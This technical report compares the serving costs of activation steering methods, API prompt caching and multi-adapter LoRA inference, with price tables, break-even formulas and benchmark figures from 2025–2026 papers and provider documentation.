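DIRECTER makes a model follow its instructions more closely by enlarging the keys of the instruction's tokens in the KV cache. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tested it on the instruction-tuned version of the reference model. For each answer token, the software does the following:

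1. It runs an ordinary pass and looks at the two most likely tokens. If the runner-up is less than half as likely as the favourite, it skips steering.
2. Otherwise, it runs another pass with enlarged keys in all 32 layers.
3. It accepts the steered result if the ordinary pass rated the new favourite at least half as likely as the old one.
4. If not, it halves the number of steered layers and tries again, until it accepts a result or has tried a single layer.

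One token can therefore take up to seven passes. Most take far fewer, and Kang and Kim found that the time per token rose by about 20% and throughput fell by about 16%. SpotLight, a method that adjusts attention to the instruction at every step, had less than half DIRECTER's throughput.

Before it starts the answer, DIRECTER steers each layer in turn to find which ones have the most influence. This delays the first token to 1.160 seconds, compared with 0.028 seconds without steering and 0.031 seconds with a few-shot prompt.

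By the earlier H100 estimates, a prompt would need about 21,000 tokens to delay the first token this much, and about 25,000 to slow decode by 20% for a single request. These equivalents are rough because they compare measurements of research code with an idealized GPU, but few system prompts are nearly that long.

DIRECTER also can't replace the prompt, since it works on the instruction's keys, so its computation is added to the prompt's. It averaged 76.5% across Kang and Kim's benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for the few-shot prompt and 70.0% for the plain instruction. Memory use grew by 185 MB during generation, about 90 MB more than without steering. Kang and Kim suspect that most of the difference is avoidable, because their code keeps storing attention data it needs only for ranking the layers.

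Steered passes would probably add more time when the engine serves many requests together. Suppose each request needs a steered pass at 5% of its tokens. In a batch of 64, at least one request would need a steered pass at 96% of the steps, and every extra pass reads all the weights again. The time per step could then nearly double, unless the engine could combine one request's steered pass with another's ordinary pass.

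#### DSAS

DSAS adjusts the strength of a steering vector without extra passes. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier for each layer that estimates how closely an activation resembles unwanted text, such as toxic language. For an ordinary steering vector *v*, the result is:

*h*′ = *h* + *g*(*h*) α*v*

Here *g*(*h*) is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1. Harmless tokens get a value near 0, so they barely change. On Qwen2.5-7B, a plain vector reduced toxic answers from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding DSAS reduced them to 9.8% with almost the same accuracy on general knowledge. The main comparison covers only steering methods, so it doesn't show whether a prompt would have worked as well.

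At the reference model's width, DSAS takes about 524,000 operations per token to run the classifier and apply the scaled vector in all 32 layers, almost exactly as many as attending to one more token of prompt. By this count, DSAS should add far less computation than any useful system prompt.

The measured overhead is higher. On an A100, Qwen2.5-7B generated 26.2 tokens per second without steering, 25.6 with a plain vector and 24.6 with DSAS, so the time per token rose by about 2% with the plain vector and 7% with DSAS. The plain vector's slowdown is similar to the 3% that Feng and colleagues measured for AUSteer.

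Fixed software overhead probably explains most of this, since the GPU takes time to start each operation, however small. The unsteered 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 26.9 tokens per second, hardly more than the 7-billion-parameter one, although it has far fewer weights to read. A production engine spends less time on each token, so the same few milliseconds would be a larger share of that time unless the engine combined the extra steps with existing ones.

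#### When adaptive steering takes longer than a prompt

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also timed prefill for inputs of 256 and 1,024 tokens. The difference between the two times is the time that a 768-token prompt adds. Dividing it by the time that DSAS adds to each decode step gives the answer length beyond which DSAS is slower than the prompt.

| Requests at once | Extra prefill for 768 tokens | Extra time per step, plain vector | Extra time per step, DSAS | DSAS is slower for answers longer than |
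|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 ms | 0.9 ms | 2.5 ms | 18 tokens |
| 4 | 235 ms | 0.6 ms | 2.8 ms | 85 tokens |
| 16 | 899 ms | 0.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 470 tokens |
| 64 | 3,635 ms | 0.9 ms | 1.6 ms | 2,200 tokens |

For a single request, DSAS takes longer than the prompt once the answer exceeds about one sentence, and the plain vector takes longer than the prompt after about 50 tokens. With 64 requests at once, DSAS is faster than the prompt for any answer of ordinary length, because the time to prefill the prompt grows with the number of requests, while DSAS adds a similar delay to each step whatever the batch size.

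The break-even lengths exclude the small delay that DSAS adds to prefill and the time that a longer KV cache adds to decode. They also apply only if the server processes the prompt afresh for every request. If the server has cached the prompt, almost all of the extra prefill disappears, and for a single request DSAS is slower almost from the first token. In a large batch, the result also depends on whether the attention kernel reads the cached prompt once for the whole batch or separately for each request.

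## What a long system prompt costs through an API, and what caching saves

On Claude Opus 5.5, a 3,000-token system prompt costs about $600 for a million requests if the API reads it from a cache. A 400-token prompt costs more, about $1,600, because it is too short to cache. The saving depends on every request starting with exactly the same text and on requests arriving often enough to keep the cached copy from expiring.

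### How providers reuse a prompt

After a model has processed a prompt, the provider can keep its KV cache for a while and reuse it when another request starts with the same text, so the model skips prefill for that part. The shared text has to be a prefix, meaning it runs unbroken from the first token of the request. Above the first layer, a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so a change near the start invalidates everything stored after it. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, warns that a single different character in the first 1,024 tokens causes a cache miss.

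Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes the process for Claude:

1. The developer marks the end of the reusable text with a breakpoint.
2. Anthropic's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of everything up to the breakpoint, and looks for a stored entry with the same hash.
3. If there is none, it checks up to 19 earlier positions in the request, in case a previous request stored a shorter prefix.
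4. If it finds a match, the model loads that entry and processes only the rest. This is a cache read, or hit.
5. Text between the match and the breakpoint, or the whole prefix if nothing matched, goes through the model and into a new entry. This is a cache write.

The prefix starts with the definitions of any tools the model can call, followed by the system prompt and the conversation, so changing a tool definition invalidates the cache for everything after it. Tool definitions can be longer than the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the text editor tool adds 974 tokens on recent models, the tools for operating a computer add about 4,500, and the browser tools add about 6,600.

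Every provider also sets a minimum prompt length for caching. The minimum is 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,024 for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on. In June 2026 it was 4,096 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a copy of Google's guide at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Anthropic's API processes shorter prompts at full price without returning an error, so developers have to check the token counts returned with each answer to see whether a prompt was cached. Minimums can also change for an existing model. Google's *Context caching* listed a minimum of 1,024 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025, and by June 2026 the minimum was 2,048.

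A cache entry on Anthropic's API lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it for free. The five minutes start when a request starts, so if an answer takes four minutes to generate, the next request has to start within about a minute of the answer finishing.

To use the cache, a request also has to reach a machine that holds the entry. OpenAI stores entries on individual machines and routes each request partly by a hash of its first tokens. Above 15 requests per minute, some requests can overflow to other machines, each of which has to process the prompt once. The reference workload of one million requests a month averages 23 per minute, so it would probably use at least two machines, but the few extra cache writes would cost almost nothing at that volume.

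### What providers charge

Anthropic and OpenAI charge more than the ordinary input price to write tokens to the cache and far less to read them from it. The table gives both prices as multiples of the ordinary input price, as of 22 November 2026 for Anthropic and 23 November 2026 for OpenAI.

| Model | Write | Entry lasts | Read | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 or 2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour | 0.025 | 512 tokens |
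| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 1.25 or 2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour | 0.05 | 512 tokens |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.25 or 2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour | 0.1 | 512 tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.25 or 2.5 | 30 minutes or 12 hours | 0.05 | 1,024 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 or 2.5 | 30 minutes or 12 hours | 0.1 | 1,024 tokens |

OpenAI's charge for cache writes is recent. OpenAI's *Pricing*, from September 2026, lists one for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra but none for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. OpenAI keeps cache entries for at least their stated lifetimes. A read renews a 30-minute entry but not a 12-hour one, so the 12-hour option makes sense only for prompts with gaps of more than 30 minutes between requests.

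Google offers implicit caching, which is automatic, and explicit caching, in which the developer pays to store content for a chosen time. As of 9 June, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2.00 per million ordinary input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens, and $4.50 per million tokens per hour for storage, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Slashing Gemini API Costs With Context Caching* (2026). Google lists the same prices for cached tokens and storage. Terms for the newer Gemini 4 models may differ.

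Explicit caching saves $1.80 per million cached tokens on each request. Storage costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour, so caching covers that fee at 4.50 / 1.80 = 2.5 requests an hour, whatever the prompt's length. Creating the cache entry costs extra. For a million requests a month with a 5,000-token prompt, the reads would cost $1,000 and the storage $16, compared with $10,000 without caching. Google's Interactions API supports only implicit caching, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Context caching* (2026).

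### How many reads pay for a write

Let *w* be the write multiplier and *r* the read multiplier. If the first of *N* requests writes the prompt and all the others read it, the total cost is:

*w* + (*N* − 1)*r*

One unit is the price of processing the prompt once without caching, so *N* uncached requests cost *N* units. With *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.1, caching reduces the cost of ten requests from 10 units to 2.15.

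Caching is cheaper when the number of reads exceeds (*w* − 1) / (1 − *r*). For a five-minute write on most Claude models, this threshold is 0.28, so one read is enough. A one-hour write and OpenAI's 12-hour write each need two reads.

In production, some requests miss. If a share *h* of requests hit and the rest each write the prompt again, the average cost per request is *hr* + (1 − *h*)*w*. This is below the uncached price of 1 when:

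*h* > (*w* − 1) / (*w* − *r*)

On Opus 5.5, caching saves money when the hit rate is above 21% with five-minute writes, or above 51% with one-hour writes. On GPT-6.1 Sol with 12-hour writes, the threshold is 61%. Below these rates, cache writes cost more than cache reads save.

Caching also shortens the wait for the first token, but not by much for short prompts. In 2,300 test runs reported in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, cached requests were 7% faster at 1,024 tokens and 67% faster at more than 150,000. Cached tokens still count towards OpenAI's limits on tokens per minute.

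### A long cached prompt and a short uncached one

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, $5 for a five-minute write and $0.20 for a read. At one million requests a month, a system prompt costs:

| System prompt on Opus 5.5 | Price per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, too short to cache | $4.00 | $1,600 |
| The same prompt extended to 512 tokens, cached | $0.20 | $102 |
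| 1,000 tokens, cached | $0.20 | $200 |
| 3,000 tokens, cached | $0.20 | $600 |
| 3,000 tokens, uncached | $4.00 | $12,000 |

The cached rows exclude the cost of writing the prompt to the cache. Writing 3,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents, so a write every five minutes all month would add only $130. Apart from the prompt, the 300-token questions cost $1,200 and the 300-token answers $6,000. A 3,000-token cached prompt adds about 8% to the rest of the bill, compared with 167% without caching.

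Caching only works if the prompt reaches the model's minimum length. For Claude Opus 4.6 the minimum is 4,096 tokens, so the 3,000-token prompt would not be cached and would cost $15,000 at the model's price of $5 per million input tokens. Amazon Bedrock sets its own minimums for Claude, which may differ from Anthropic's.

The 400-token prompt is too short to cache only if nothing else is in the prefix. Putting the text editor tool's definition before it brings the prefix to 1,374 tokens, well above the minimum. Earlier messages in a conversation also count, so after one 300-token question, the next turn can reuse a 700-token prefix made up of the prompt and that question.

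#### When extending a prompt saves money

OpenAI's guide has a formula for deciding whether to extend a short prompt to the minimum length. Suppose a prompt has *L* tokens and the minimum is *M*. Sending the short prompt *N* times costs *NL*, measured in ordinary input tokens. Extending it to *M* tokens, writing it once and reading it every other time costs *M*[*w* + (*N* − 1)*r*]. Setting the two equal and dividing by *N* gives the break-even length:

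*L* = *M*(*r* + (*w* − *r*)/*N*)

Extending a prompt to the caching minimum saves money only if the prompt is already longer than this length. With OpenAI's minimum of 1,024 tokens, *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.1, the break-even length is 102.4 + 1,177.6/*N* tokens. Over ten requests, extending saves money for prompts of at least 221 tokens. For a 103-token prompt, it takes 1,963 requests to save money, and for a prompt of 102 tokens or fewer, extending never does.

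Opus 5.5 has a lower caching minimum and cheaper cache reads, so padding a prompt to 512 tokens saves money if the prompt is longer than 25.6 + 614.4/*N* tokens, where *N* is the number of requests. At a million requests, padding saves money for almost any shorter system prompt of more than a sentence or two.

The formula assumes that every request after the first hits the cache. *Prompt Caching 201*, which uses the rules from before GPT-5.6, gives an example with misses, in which extending a 900-token prompt to 1,100 tokens saves 33% at a 50% hit rate. If each miss also incurs the current 1.25 write multiplier, the saving falls to about 18%.

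Extra text can change the model's answers, so the developer should repeat the release tests after adding it. The addition should be useful, such as another worked example or a clearer description of a difficult case, because filler takes up the same space in the context without improving anything.

### What causes cache misses

#### Text that changes before the breakpoint

The most expensive mistake is to put a timestamp, a request number or a user's name before the breakpoint. Every request then has a different hash and writes a new cache entry that no later request can read. For the 3,000-token prompt on Opus 5.5, this would cost $15,000 a month, 25 times as much as a working cache and $3,000 more than not caching.

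Anthropic's automatic caching can cause the same problem because it places the breakpoint on the last cacheable block, which in a single-question request usually contains the user's question. The developer has to set an explicit breakpoint at the end of the fixed text and put anything variable after it. A timestamp that the model doesn't need can go in the request's metadata, outside the prompt.

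Changing settings can cause a cache miss, just as changing the text can. On Claude, turning web search on or off alters the system prompt, and reordering the tools invalidates the whole cached prefix. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, also warns against changing the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, mid-conversation. Some recent models, including Opus 5, allow this change without a cache miss.

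#### Sparse or simultaneous requests

If requests arrive at random, with an average of λ per hour, the chance that the next one comes after the cache entry has expired is *e*^(−λ*T*), where *T* is the entry's lifetime in hours. Each time this happens, the prompt has to be written to the cache again. The table shows how this affects the cost of the 3,000-token prompt, which is $12.00 per thousand requests on Opus 5.5 without caching.

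| Average requests per hour | Five-minute entries, per thousand requests | One-hour entries, per thousand requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.85 | $9.21 |
| 4 | $10.92 | $1.03 |
| 12 | $5.90 | $0.60 |
| 60 | $0.70 | $0.60 |

At four requests an hour, five-minute cache entries save only 9%, while one-hour entries save 91% even though they cost more to write. The difference nearly disappears at one request a minute. An internal tool with a few dozen users may well get requests at a rate where the longer lifetime matters.

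Requests that arrive too close together can also miss the cache. On Anthropic's API, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started, so fifty simultaneous requests with a new prompt could each incur the charge for a cache write. Martin recommends loading the cache first with a request that produces no output. OpenAI has a similar option for GPT-5.6 and later.

#### Many variants

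Each variant of a system prompt needs its own cache entry if the variants differ near the start. Suppose a company serves 1,000 customers, each of whom sends 1,000 requests a month at random times, or about 1.4 an hour. The system prompt has 2,800 tokens that all customers share and 200 that are specific to each customer.

| Arrangement on Opus 5.5 | Monthly cost of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Shared text first and cached, customer's text uncached | $1,360 plus writes |
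| Customer's text first, one-hour entries | $6,400 |
| No caching | $12,000 |
| Customer's text first, five-minute entries | $13,400 |

The same 3,000 tokens cost about ten times as much in the worst order as in the best. If the customers' prompts have little text in common, reordering doesn't help, and the developer pays the costs in the second row.

Providers also keep some caches separate even when the text is identical. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, organizations never share caches with each other, and on Anthropic's own API, workspaces within one organization don't either. OpenAI lets a developer assign a key to each customer, which separates their cache accounting. Separate keys make bills easier to explain and stop one customer from guessing another's text by watching for cache hits, but the same text must be written to the cache again for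 each key.

#### Misses on GPT-5.6 and later

In July 2026 a developer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026) that caching had stopped working for a business analytics application. Each request began with the same description of a database, about 40,000 tokens long, and ended with a short question. On GPT-5.6, the API read 40,132 tokens from the cache when a question was repeated, but for each new question it read none and wrote the whole prompt to the cache again. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini handled the same kind of request correctly.

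This happened because OpenAI changed where it places cache breakpoints. Older models store entries at regular intervals, so a new request can match part of an earlier one. By default, GPT-5.6 stores one entry that ends with the latest message, which here included the changing question. In a test, the developer set an explicit breakpoint at the end of the fixed text, and requests with different questions then read all 4,199 tokens up to that point from the cache.

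The developer estimated the overcharge at about ten times by comparing the ordinary price of $5 per million tokens with the cached price of $0.50. With the charge for writing to the cache included, the overcharge was 12.5 times, or 25 cents per question instead of 2 cents. OpenAI still describes this type of cache miss in its November guide and recommends the same fix.

GPT-6.2 models introduced another way to lose the discount. With these models, the text of the top-level "instructions" field in OpenAI's Responses API goes after the conversation, and OpenAI charges the full input price for it on every request. To make a system prompt in that field eligible for caching, a developer has to move it to the first developer message.

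In a forum post, *Gemini-3.1-flash-lite* (2026), a developer using Google's API with a stable prefix of about 50,000 tokens reported losing the implicit caching discount at the end of June. The API's token counts still included some cached tokens, but the bill showed no savings. This is a single report, but it is a good reason to compare the API's token counts with the bill.

### Prompt lengths and hit rates in practice

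The fixed prefixes in these two reports are 40 to 50 times as long as the reference system prompt. At Opus 5.5 prices, 40,000 tokens cost 16 cents per request without caching and 0.8 cents with it. Both developers complained about their bills, so they probably had longer prompts than most. Still, the browser tools alone take up about 6,600 tokens, and an agent with several sets of tools can easily have a prefix of more than 10,000.

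The developer from the OpenAI thread measured about 93% of prompt tokens read from the cache on GPT-5.5 in production, but needed a workaround of sending one very short request with the fixed text before the real ones. OpenAI reports that a coding customer's cache hit rate rose from 60% to 87% after it added a key that helped send related requests to the same machine. From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI handles this routing automatically.

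OpenAI calculates the hit rate as cached tokens divided by all input tokens, so the highest possible rate is the proportion of the input that is fixed text. For the reference request, that is 1,000 out of 1,300 tokens, or 77%. With a 3,000-token system prompt, it is 91%. OpenAI describes a deployment that grades finished chatbot conversations against a fixed rubric just over the minimum length for caching, and its hit rate is about 70%. If the conversations average about 440 tokens, that is the highest possible rate. A developer should calculate this maximum before trying to improve a rate that looks low.

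Caching cuts the total bill by a smaller percentage than the discount on cached tokens, because output costs the same. In a test on a customer service benchmark with Opus 5.5, Martin found that about 93% of the prompt could be cached, and caching it cut total spending by about 73% with no change in the pass rate. Counting only the price of cache reads, the input bill should have fallen by about 88%, which suggests that input made up more than four-fifths of the original spending. Such a high share is typical of agents, which resend a growing conversation at every step. In the reference workload with a 1,000-token prompt, caching lowers the monthly total by only 34%, from $11,200 to $7,400, because the answers alone cost $6,000.

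## Serving many fine-tuned adapters on one model

A developer can serve dozens of LoRA variants from one copy of the base model by keeping each adapter separate from its weights. For 64 lightly used variants of the reference model, this takes one GPU instead of 16. However, decoding slows as more adapters share a batch, and variants can't share the KV cache of a common system prompt unless their adapters apply only to the tokens after it.

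### Merged and separate adapters

A merged adapter adds no compute to a request, but each variant needs its own 16.1 GB copy of the reference model. An 80 GB GPU has room for four copies and some KV cache, so 64 variants need 16 GPUs, which cost $48 an hour at the earlier rate of $3 per GPU-hour. Sixty-four unmerged rank-16 adapters take up 5.4 GB in total, so they fit on one GPU with a single copy of the model.

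Requests to different merged copies of the model can't share a batch, so if each of 64 variants has one request in progress, a GPU has to read 16.1 GB of merged weights for every token it generates.

Another option is to keep one copy of the model and swap adapters by subtracting one adapter's *BA* from the weights and adding the next. On the reference model, each swap reads and rewrites 14 GB of layer weights, which takes at least 8 milliseconds on an H100. Requests for every other variant have to wait in the meantime. Shen, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *EdgeLoRA* that such swaps drastically reduce throughput. Their system, built for small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 5, keeps adapters separate from the model's weights and batches requests for different adapters together. It reached two to four times the throughput of llama.cpp, an engine for consumer hardware that could only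 batch requests for the same adapter.

Merging still makes sense for the most popular variants. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of traffic at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in production. The top five received over 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%. The company could merge each of those five into its own copy of the base model and run these copies on dedicated servers, while the other adapters share the remaining servers.

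### How a GPU computes a mixed batch

During decode, each request in the batch contributes one activation. For request *i*, which uses adapter *a*, a layer's matrix has to produce:

*y*ᵢ = *W*₀*x*ᵢ + *B*ₐ*A*ₐ*x*ᵢ

The first term uses the same weights for every request, so the GPU can compute it for all of them together:

1. It multiplies all the activations by *W*₀ in one operation and reads *W*₀ only once.
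2. It groups the activations by adapter and multiplies each group by that adapter's *A*. At rank 16, this shrinks an activation from 4,096 numbers to 16.
3. It multiplies each group by the adapter's *B*, which expands the 16 numbers to the matrix's full output width.
4. It adds each result to the output of step 1 for the same request.

Early software started a separate GPU kernel for each request's adapter, which wasted most of the benefit of batching. Two systems from 2023 solved this. Punica combined the small multiplications for different adapters into one kernel, and S-LoRA added memory management that stores thousands of adapters in the server's main memory and copies the active ones to the GPU. The widely used open-source inference engine vLLM now includes kernels derived from Punica's.

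Each different adapter in a batch adds 83.9 MB to what the GPU reads at every decode step. If 64 reference requests without a system prompt each use a different adapter, the GPU reads 25.2 GB per step instead of the 19.8 GB it would read with no adapters, and the step takes 27% longer. If all 64 use the same adapter, the step takes 0.4% longer.

Merging would avoid this overhead but save only about a sixth of a request's total GPU time. A merged variant therefore needs enough traffic to keep its own GPU almost as busy as a shared one.

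### Slower decoding with many adapters

In practice, the slowdown can be much larger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, timed batches of 256 requests in vLLM on H100s. Going from 8 to 128 adapters raised the median time per step from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on Mistral 7B and from 21.9 to 48.8 on Llama 3.2 3B. Reading 120 more rank-16 adapters should take only about 3 milliseconds on Mistral 7B, because its layers have the same dimensions as the reference model's.

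Much of the extra time comes from how vLLM divides the work. It splits the batch into tiles of, say, 16 requests, and for each adapter it starts enough tiles to cover the whole batch. In a batch of 256, an adapter with ten requests gets 16 tiles but needs only one. The other 15 stop without computing anything, but the GPU still spends time starting them.

LoRazor reduces this waste by sizing the kernels to the largest group of requests that share an adapter. If a few groups are much larger than the rest, it handles them separately in step 3. These changes don't alter the computation.

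LoRazor also drops a request's adapter partway through the answer and lets the base model generate all the remaining tokens. After each token, a small classifier estimates from the latest activation whether dropping the adapter would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested both changes with 128 adapters, made by copying four trained for mathematics, database queries, medical questions and science questions. The table shows how many requests LoRazor completed per second relative to vLLM.

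| Change | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Resized kernels only | 2.33 times | 2.44 times |
| Early dropping of adapters only | 1.14 times | 1.42 times |
| Both | 2.56 times | 3.02 times |

With both changes, accuracy fell by 2.89% on average relative to using the adapters throughout. Early dropping caused this loss and raised throughput by only 10% and 24% over the resized kernels alone. It is also risky for behaviour control, because the tests used short answers, about 50 to 65 tokens on average, and scored them only for correctness. An adapter that sets a tone has to work throughout the answer, so a developer would do better to use only the resized kernels.

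The gains also depend on how many adapters are in use. With four adapters, the full system was 4% faster than vLLM on the Llama model and 12% faster on Mistral. With 128 adapters, of which 24 received 80% of the requests, it was 2.05 times as fast as vLLM on Llama and 2.24 times as fast on Mistral.

### Adapters of different ranks

A high-rank adapter can also slow down lower-rank adapters in the same batch, because Punica's and S-LoRA's kernels size their work to the highest rank in the batch. Jaiswal and colleagues served rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together on Llama 7B. For the rank-8 requests, the 95th-percentile delay before the first token was 84% higher than on a server with only rank-8 adapters.

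High-rank adapters are slow even when served alone. With a 2,000-token prompt, prefill took 2.7 times as long with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 one. The larger adapter adds only about 2% to the model's operation count, so the difference must come mostly from how the software runs it. A developer who trains all the variants can avoid the problem by giving them the same low rank. Baseten's results suggest that rank 8 is enough even for tens of thousands of examples.

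A host can choose which server runs each adapter, even though it can't choose the ranks of its customers' adapters. LoRAServe, a system by Jaiswal and colleagues, estimates the demand for each adapter and calculates how many servers each rank needs. It then places adapters of similar rank together while balancing the load, and repeats this as traffic changes.

The main tests of LoRAServe used four servers, each running Llama 7B on four A100 GPUs. The requests came from a production record of five adapters and were divided among 50, 100 or 200 adapter names. At the same limit on delay, LoRAServe handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA with fixed placement. It handled at most 20% more than Toppings, which balances load but ignores rank when placing requests. Much of the advantage over S-LoRA therefore probably comes from better load balancing, which a host could get without sorting adapters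 by rank.

### Memory and loading delays

Adapters take up GPU memory that the KV cache could otherwise use. On the reference model, a rank-16 adapter takes as much memory as 640 tokens of cache, slightly more than a request with a 300-token question and a 300-token answer. Keeping 200 adapters loaded therefore leaves room for about 210 fewer such requests.

Rarely used adapters can stay in the server's ordinary memory until a request needs them. Copying one to the GPU takes under 2 milliseconds at about 50 GB per second, the connection speed in *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). Long delays occur when GPU memory is full, because a new adapter has to wait until requests for another one finish.

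Chen and colleagues tested 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on eight GPUs with 96 GB of memory each. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in GPU memory, the 95th-percentile wait for the first decoded token reached hundreds of seconds, excluding prefill. The GPUs also ran smaller batches than they could have handled, because requests whose adapters weren't in memory couldn't join them.

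Adapters fill the available space sooner on mixture-of-experts models because each expert, a separate feed-forward network within a layer, needs its own adapter matrices. The sizes below come from Chen and colleagues and match those of rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone.

| Model | Experts per layer | Size of weights | Size of one adapter | Adapters that fit in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
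| Llama 3 8B | None | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

An adapter for Qwen3 30B-A3B is about a tenth of the size of the model, while one for Llama 3 8B is just over 1% of the size of its model. Lowering the rank or leaving out the experts would make the Qwen3 adapter smaller, but Thinking Machines' results on Llama suggest that adapters work less well without the feed-forward matrices.

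InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs. At each layer, the main GPUs send activations over a fast network and continue with the base model's multiplications while the adapter GPUs compute the low-rank updates. Several copies of the base model can share one set of adapter GPUs, so the host can add room for adapters without adding another copy of the model.

Chen and colleagues compared InfiniLoRA with vLLM's version of S-LoRA, using 512 adapters and five mixture-of-experts models. Each system had a total of 16 Nvidia Hopper GPUs for four of the models and eight for the smallest. On average, InfiniLoRA handled 3.05 times the request rate while keeping the 95th-percentile wait below 0.25 seconds and the average time per token below 0.1 seconds. Total throughput rose by only 7.3%. The system is therefore useful to a host that promises fast responses, but much less useful for overnight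 batch jobs. The models had random weights, so the test measured speed but not answer quality.

In a smaller test with 256 adapters, moving the adapters alone raised the 95th-percentile wait from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds because of the network traffic. The wait fell sharply only after Chen and colleagues also overlapped communication with computation, loaded adapters layer by layer and wrote faster kernels.

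### Why variants can't share a cached prefix

A KV cache computed under one adapter is wrong for another. If an adapter adds Δ_K to the key matrix *W*_K, the keys for the input activations *X* are:

*K* = *X*(*W*_K + Δ_K)

The values change in the same way. Restricting the adapter to other matrices doesn't prevent this, because the output of the first adapted layer changes *X* for every layer above it. For example, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices alone changes the keys and values from the second layer up.

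To prevent mix-ups, vLLM includes the adapter's ID in the hash that identifies each block of cached tokens. Requests for the same variant can still reuse a cached system prompt, but each variant needs its own cached copy, even when the prompts are identical. For 64 variants with the 1,000-token reference prompt, the copies take up 8.4 GB, more than the adapters themselves.

Separate caches also take more GPU time. By the earlier estimates, a reference request takes 40 milliseconds with a shared cached prompt, 52 with separate copies and 92 with no cached prompt. A variant that gets a request every few hours will usually have no cached prompt, because the engine will have reused the memory. The simplest way to avoid this is to train the shared instructions into each adapter and shorten the system prompt.

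*Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) tried using the base model's cache with ordinary adapters anyway, and the results depended on where the adapter took over. A question-answering adapter scored 5.4 points lower when it processed the question itself than when the base model processed the whole prefix. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 10.6 points, and the adapter was already weak, so this may not hold for a better one. Translating the base model's keys and values for the adapter added computation without improving the answers.

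### Activated LoRA

Activated LoRA, which Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, developed at IBM, makes the base model's cache valid for every adapter. The adapter changes nothing until a short invocation sequence appears in the text:

- before the sequence, *K* = *XW*_K, as in the base model;
- from the sequence onwards, *K* = *X*(*W*_K + Δ_K).

Queries and values follow the same rule. Since a token attends only to earlier ones, everything before the invocation sequence is identical to what the base model would compute, so any number of adapters can share one cached copy of it. If the base model or another adapter continues the conversation, though, it has to reprocess the tokens that the first adapter generated.

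The method suits pipelines in which several adapters process the same long text. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) added it to vLLM and tested one such pipeline on H100s, with models of 8 to 123 billion parameters. The base model generated a 256-token answer, and an adapter then generated a 16-token assessment of it. With 1,024-token prompts, the cache hit rate for the adapter's step was 84% with activated LoRA and zero with ordinary LoRA. With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, that step was up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA.

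A chatbot with short prompts and longer answers would gain far less. Sharing the system prompt's cache saves at most 52 of the reference request's 92 milliseconds, making the request a little over twice as fast at best.

#### Accuracy and rank

Greenewald and colleagues trained activated and ordinary LoRA adapters on seven tasks and four models, searching over ranks and learning rates for each. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA, but individual results varied widely. On the reference model, activated LoRA scored 35.2% on a task of altering Hindi sentences, compared with 86.1% for ordinary LoRA. On a question-writing task, it scored 88.9%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary LoRA. They attribute the variation to small datasets and a limited search, so the averages are a poor guide to how a particular behaviour will turn out.

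They also trained adapters for practical checks, such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An activated adapter caught 86.3% of jailbreaks, while an ordinary adapter caught 89.8% with slightly fewer false alarms.

Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than ordinary LoRA because it has to use the base model's keys and values for the prompt, which an ordinary adapter can change to make the information it needs easier to pick up later. Li, Greenewald and colleagues used rank 32 for activated adapters and rank 8 for ordinary ones in their speed tests. On the reference model's query, key and value matrices, this increases an adapter's size from 9 MB to 38 MB. The extra 28 MB or so is much less than the 131 MB that a separate copy of the system prompt's cache takes up.

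### What hosting a variant costs

At $3 an hour, an H100 costs about $2,190 a month. If 64 separate adapters share it, each variant costs $34. A merged variant costs $548 if four copies share the GPU, or $2,190 if it has the GPU to itself. These prices assume that one GPU can handle the traffic and leave out spare capacity for failures.

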